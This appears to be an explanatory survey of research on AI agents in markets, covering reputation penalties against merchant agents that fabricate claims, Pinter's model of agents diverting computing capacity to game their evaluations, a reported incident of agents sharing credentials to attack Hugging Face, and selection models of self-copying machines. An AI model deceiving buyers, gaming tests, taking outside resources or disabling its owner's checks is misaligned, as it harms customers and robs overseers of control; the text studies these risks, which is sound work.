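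Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the platform ignores complaint rates of up to 7.5%. Above that level, it lowers the merchant's rating, which runs from 0 to 1, by

penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × rating) × (complaint rate − 0.075)

where c sets the overall strength. If c is 1 and 17.5% of customers complain, a merchant with a rating near zero faces a penalty of 0.10, while one with a perfect rating loses 0.46. The penalty rises with the rating because buyers are less suspicious of trusted sellers and complain less often when misled. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty that counted every complaint.

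The penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote. It protected buyers by steering them away from merchants with low ratings. Merchants became more honest only when the software also gave them a short note after their score fell. The note suggested that they reconsider whatever might have reduced their reputation and sales, but did not mention honesty. When the note stayed in the merchant's memory, fabrication fell to 16% for Gemma-3-27B and 20% for Llama-3.3-70B. A neutral note sent at the same times had almost no effect.

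These agents did not learn from lost sales until something prompted them to look for the cause. A platform may be unable to add such a prompt, because the merchant's owner controls the agent's instructions. The owner has a reason to add it only if the penalty makes lying unprofitable.

### Training for good market conduct

The most direct alternative is to train an agent for good conduct instead of sales. Karten and colleagues did this with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model in both of their markets. When the trained model ran some firms in the price war, the other firms' survival rate rose from zero to 68%. Training improved fraud detection much less, from 88% to 92%.

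The researchers scored 20 models on the average of four measures: stability, resistance to fraud, firm survival and profit. The trained model scored 0.79, up from 0.47 before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.38. A model's size did not predict its score. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.57, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.18.

This is reasonable evidence that general ability does not guarantee good market conduct, although size is only a rough measure of ability. It is weaker evidence that the small model behaves better in general, because that model had trained on the kinds of market used in the test.

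The score also reflects a particular view of good conduct, since it counts firms' survival as welfare and does not reward low prices. In the price-war market, the trained model settled on a price of about $2, twice the unit cost. That kept more firms in business, but customers paid well above $1.33, the price that would have covered the firms' costs in the example with 30 customers a day.

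## A model of agents that want something other than profit

Most of the agents described so far either pursued money or had instructions to make it. A firm's AI agent might also pursue something that earns the firm nothing, such as a high score on its own performance tests. In November 2026, Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, published a model to examine whether market prices would restrain such an agent. The agent in the model weighs its firm's profit against a task that the owner never approved, so profit is one of its goals and not merely a limit on what it can do.

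### Useful work and test scores

The model has many identical firms, each with a fixed amount of computing capacity, A. Each firm's agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task. In Pinter's running example, a software firm's agent spends computing time on passing its evaluations without delivering the software the owner wants. The owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The owner then hires staff to work with the capacity that the agent leaves for useful work.

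The agent chooses b to make this total as large as possible:

J = m(X) × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀)

Π is the firm's profit from its useful capacity at current prices and wages. The second term is the proxy score, the agent's reward for apparent success. The weight ψ sets how much the agent values that score. Each extra unit of diversion adds less to the score than the one before, and these gains shrink faster when b₀ is smaller.

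X is the total amount that all the agents divert, and m(X) is the share of profit that firms can expect to keep. It is less than one because diversion can cause a loss common to all firms, for example by disrupting software that many of them use. The chance of such a loss is q, and a share ρ of income survives it:

q = 1 − e^(−ξX) and m = 1 − q + ρq

Here ξ measures how quickly diversion raises the risk. If the chance of a loss is 40% and a loss would leave half of all income intact, firms can expect to keep 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80%, of their profit.

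The agent diverts capacity until one more unit would be worth the same to it in either use:

m(X) Π_a = ψ / (b₀ + b)

Π_a is the extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity, so the left side is the expected profit that the firm gives up when the agent diverts another unit. The right side is what the agent gains in score. If the left side is larger even when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, even though its goal is misaligned.

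### Scarcity against common risk

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Pinter. Suppose ψ is 4, b₀ is 1, and the firm has ample capacity.

| Situation | Π_a | m | Capacity diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Useful capacity becomes scarcer | 1.25 | 1 | 2.2 |
| Common risk then rises | 1.25 | 0.8 | 3 |

At the starting point, 4/(1 + 3) equals 1, so the agent diverts 3 units. When useful work becomes 25% more profitable, diversion falls to 2.2 units. Firms then expect to keep only 0.8 of their profit because of common risk. Since 0.8 × 1.25 equals 1, the agent diverts 3 units again.

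Part of the rise in Π_a comes through wages. When agents across the economy divert more, the useful AI capacity that staff work with shrinks, so firms want fewer staff. The number of workers is fixed, so wages fall until everyone has a job. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful capacity more profitable, which gives agents a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

Common risk weakens the restraint because it threatens profit but not the score. An agent that passes a test today gets its reward even if a disaster later destroys the firm's income. If the disaster reduced the score by the same proportion as profit, common risk would no longer encourage diversion, although diversion would still put people's income at risk.

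The wage effect is modest at Pinter's illustrative values. If all the agents withdrew 10% of useful capacity, wages would fall by about 2% and Π_a would rise by about 9%. Even if wages stayed the same, Π_a would rise by about 7% because each firm would have less useful capacity. Wages respond only when many misaligned agents divert capacity at once, and the model does not cover how long that response would take.

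Automation does not necessarily weaken the restraint. In a version of the model where AI takes over more tasks, reducing labour's share of output from 65% to 55% lowers wages by 11%, but it also lowers diversion from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because AI can do more profitable work.

### Three outcomes in the same economy

Because agents respond to common risk and also create it, their expectations can be self-fulfilling. Pinter gives an example with three equilibria, in which agents divert exactly as much as they expected. The table lists the three levels of diversion and what the model's formulas imply for each. Output would be 1 if agents diverted nothing.

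| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Expected output after losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 35% | 83% | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 87% | 99% | 0.66 | 0.01 |

If agents expect little diversion, profit looks safe, so they divert little. If they expect a lot, they think the firm will probably lose its profit anyway, so they pursue the score. The middle outcome is unstable. If agents start slightly away from it and keep updating their expectations to match what they last did, they move towards one of the other two.

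The agents have the same preferences in all three cases, with ψ at 0.023. If ψ rose above about 0.027, only an outcome with very high diversion would remain. A modest increase in how much agents value test scores could therefore cause a sudden collapse, even though wages and the value of useful work adjust throughout.

This example assumes extreme risks. A common loss destroys 99% of income, and the chance of one is already 39% when agents divert 10% of capacity. With milder risks, the model has only one outcome.

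### Why firms may install too much AI, or too little

An owner deciding how much capacity to buy expects the agent to divert some of it, but takes wages and common risk as given. Both rise when all firms expand together. The added useful capacity increases demand for staff, which raises wages and makes useful work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than each owner expected. The extra diversion raises common risk, which makes profit less attractive to the agents and people more likely to suffer the loss.

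Pinter proves that all three effects make private investment too high when agents divert some capacity and the feedback from common risk is not too strong. In one numerical example, people would be best off if firms installed about 14% less capacity than they choose to.

The result can reverse in an economy with two sectors. Suppose a final product needs both software and devices. If device makers install more AI and produce more devices, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. This makes useful work pay better at software firms, so their agents divert less. Total diversion falls if this reduction exceeds any increase at device makers.

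In Pinter's numerical example, agents in one sector divert 61% of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25%. An extra unit of capacity in the first sector raises total diversion by 0.63 units, while an extra unit in the second lowers it by 0.02. A small charge on AI capacity improves welfare if it applies to the first sector or to both, but reduces welfare if it applies only to the second.

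Expanding the second sector helps mainly because prices draw capacity into useful work, which accounts for about 94% of the net benefit; lower risk matters less. Across 27 variations of the example, a small expansion of that sector improved welfare in 25 but reduced total diversion in only 14. The reversal disappears if buyers can easily replace one product with the other, because the price of the first sector's product then rises too little to offset higher wages.

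In another extension, households own the AI capacity and pay for new capacity out of their income. A common loss that destroys 20% of income then leaves 20% less AI capacity in the next period. Households bear the loss and the agents learn nothing from it, but useful AI becomes scarcer, so agents divert less and the chance of another loss falls from 4.88% to 2.97%. The risk returns as households rebuild their capacity.

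### Paying to check the agent

Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. This lowers ψ, the weight on the proxy score. In the illustrative example, lowering ψ from 4 to 2 cuts diversion from 3 units to 1. But if every firm does the same, useful production expands and wages rise. If that lowers Π_a from 1 to 0.8, diversion settles at 1.5 units instead of 1.

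Owners do not account for this change in wages, so they may buy too much verification. Pinter finds that without common risk, a small coordinated cut in verification would improve welfare. With common risk, the benefit of fewer disasters may or may not outweigh the wage effect. The case for verification is clearer when the money comes from the budget for AI capacity, because moving a little spending from capacity to verification, relative to what firms would choose themselves, reduces diversion and common risk without reducing useful output.

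### Parameters supplied by language models

Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, so Pinter asked language models for estimates. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) each gave three assessments of an imaginary group of 10,000 software firms over one year. The table gives the ranges of their twelve central estimates and of the results Pinter's model calculates from them.

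| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Diversion if there were no common risk (estimate) | 1–6.5% of capacity |
| Chance of a common loss if agents diverted 10% (estimate) | 0.5–2.5% |
| Income that would survive a loss (estimate) | 80–90% |
| Diversion (calculated) | 1.0–6.6% of capacity |
| Chance of a common loss (calculated) | 0.1–1.3% |
| Diversion added by common risk (calculated) | 0.006–0.126 percentage points |

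All twelve sets of estimates lead to a single outcome with low diversion. This is very weak evidence that real diversion is low, because the language models supplied low diversion as an assumption, as Pinter acknowledges. The exercise adds only that common risk would change little if the models' guesses were right.

There is also little reason to trust the guesses. The twelve answers came from four models that probably learned from much of the same text, so they are not independent. Language models can also be poor judges of their own behaviour, as their token forecasts in Fradkin and Krishnan's bidding experiment showed.

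The models' more pessimistic estimates are not reassuring either. Their upper estimates for the chance of a loss at 10% diversion ranged from 8% to 30%. Two of the 36 scenarios they generated imply probabilities of about 68% and 83% for a common loss. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values within one model's ranges, though no model gave that combination.

### What the agent must value and cannot change

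Prices restrain the agent only if it values profit. If it gave profit no weight, it would divert everything, and a change in wages would not affect it, just as falling prices did not affect the selling program in the Flash Crash.

Pinter suggests that an agent might value the firm's business because revenue pays for its computing budget. But an agent with only that motive may want just enough profit to keep the budget. Higher profitability would then let it divert more capacity from useful work, whereas it restrains an agent that always wants more profit. Suppose the agent must earn $10 a day to keep its budget and otherwise cares only about its score. If each unit of capacity put to useful work earns $1 a day, it needs ten units there. If lower wages raise the earnings to $1.25 per unit, eight are enough, and it can divert two more to raising its score.

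The main model also assumes that each agent is too small to influence wages or common risk. In an extension, a single controller directs the agents of many firms, as an outside AI provider might. The controller takes into account that more useful work would raise wages at all its firms. If it controls half of all firms and wages take 40% of output, it counts only 80% of the profit from extra useful work. In the example with ψ at 4, that would raise diversion from 3 units to 4. But the controller also takes into account that diversion threatens all its firms with a common loss, which would lower diversion. Either effect can be larger. In the model, firms cannot influence the price of what they sell, although pricing agents have learned to do so in experiments.

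Finally, the model assumes that the agent cannot add to its fixed capacity, rewrite its own reward or disable the owner's checks. A recent incident makes this assumption doubtful. In July 2026, AI agents working on test tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) quotes investigators who found that the agents had used a message board to share credentials and methods of attack, and that one agent had set out to direct hundreds of others. If an agent can take computing power from outside its firm, it can use that power for an unauthorised task without reducing the firm's useful capacity, so Π_a does not discourage the task.

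### When competition selects the agents' goals

Pinter holds each agent's goal fixed and asks how prices change its behaviour. Over time, competition could also change which goals are common, because some agents are copied more than others. Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that the most successful agents would probably have undesirable traits, since natural selection tends to favour selfishness.

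*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models machines that produce both consumer goods and new machines, which inherit their maker's software. An efficient machine makes one replacement for itself and then turns to consumer goods. A software error could create a machine that makes slightly more copies and slightly fewer goods for people. The paper examines whether market prices could keep such machines from spreading.

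If buyers understand each machine's software perfectly, prices can contain the error. Machines that copy themselves too much sell for less, so the firms that own them find it unprofitable to supply the electricity for extra copies. But if buyers see only an imprecise measure of how many machines a firm has produced, small errors can spread. A faulty machine's numbers grow in each generation by a factor of at least

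copies it makes × chance that its reading looks normal

Suppose readings can be wrong by up to 10% in either direction, with larger errors steadily less likely, and buyers scrap every machine with an abnormal reading. A machine that makes 1.05 copies looks normal 87.5% of the time. Since 1.05 × 0.875 is about 0.92, the number of these machines shrinks by about 8% a generation, and the market removes the fault. A machine that makes 1.01 copies looks normal 99.5% of the time, so the number of these machines grows by about 0.5% a generation, and this smaller fault spreads.

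Ely and Szentes prove that with any such imprecision, the only stable outcome is that machines make only machines and people consume nothing. The proof depends on the largest measurement errors being very rare. If every error up to 10% were equally likely, the machine that makes 1.01 copies would look abnormal 5% of the time, often enough for scrapping to eliminate it. People in the model also cannot repair the software.

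Chassang tested whether agents could restrain one another by refusing to trade. Simulated farmers grew barley or hops and had to trade with each other to make beer. They then decided how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, made each farmer's decisions, guided by a short list of principles called a constitution. Each farmer could also read its trading partner's constitution.

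Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds. In every round, 40 farms closed, and farmers who had invested more beer were more likely to win the new farms that replaced them. Each new farm inherited its winner's constitution. Farmers also revised their constitutions based on recent results. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

| Starting rule | Share of beer given to people | Total beer given to people | Successful trades |
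|---|---|---|---|
| Give people at least half the beer | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Also refuse partners who do not commit to giving at least 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are not selective about their own partners | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Relax these rules when others give less | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Generosity without enforcement disappeared quickly, because generous farmers had less beer to expand with. Refusing to trade with selfish farmers slowed the decline. The strictest rule raised the share of beer that went to people, but it blocked so many trades that people received barely more beer than under the simpler boycott. By the last 20 rounds, farmers who started with any of the first three rules were giving away only about 6%. The flexible rule did best throughout, but giving declined under it too.

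Strict enforcers do badly once they are a minority, because they refuse most trades and still give beer away. In Chassang's mathematical version, farms occasionally switch between strict enforcement and selfishness, with equal probability in each direction. When switches are very rare, a population of N farms consists of enforcers for this share of the time:

(1 − s)^(N−1) / (1 + (1 − s)^(N−1))

where s is the share of beer that enforcers give to people. With ten farms and s at one half, the result is about 0.2%. Flexible enforcers avoid this trap because they stop making costly sacrifices when too few others do the same.

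These boycotts work only if agents can see their partners' principles. Chassang acknowledges that a published constitution does not prove that an agent follows it, and that boycotts would fail if a few large producers no longer needed to trade. Ely and Szentes's result also depends on how well others can see an agent's goals.

Neither model includes an owner who compares agents and decides which to keep. *The Selfish Machine*, a reply to Hendrycks, objects that people currently make such choices and may favour docile, obedient systems, much as animal breeders do. If they do, even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish AI, though the danger would be serious if AI systems reproduced without human supervision. An owner who compared profits would also have reason to replace Pinter's agent, because its diversion costs the firm money.
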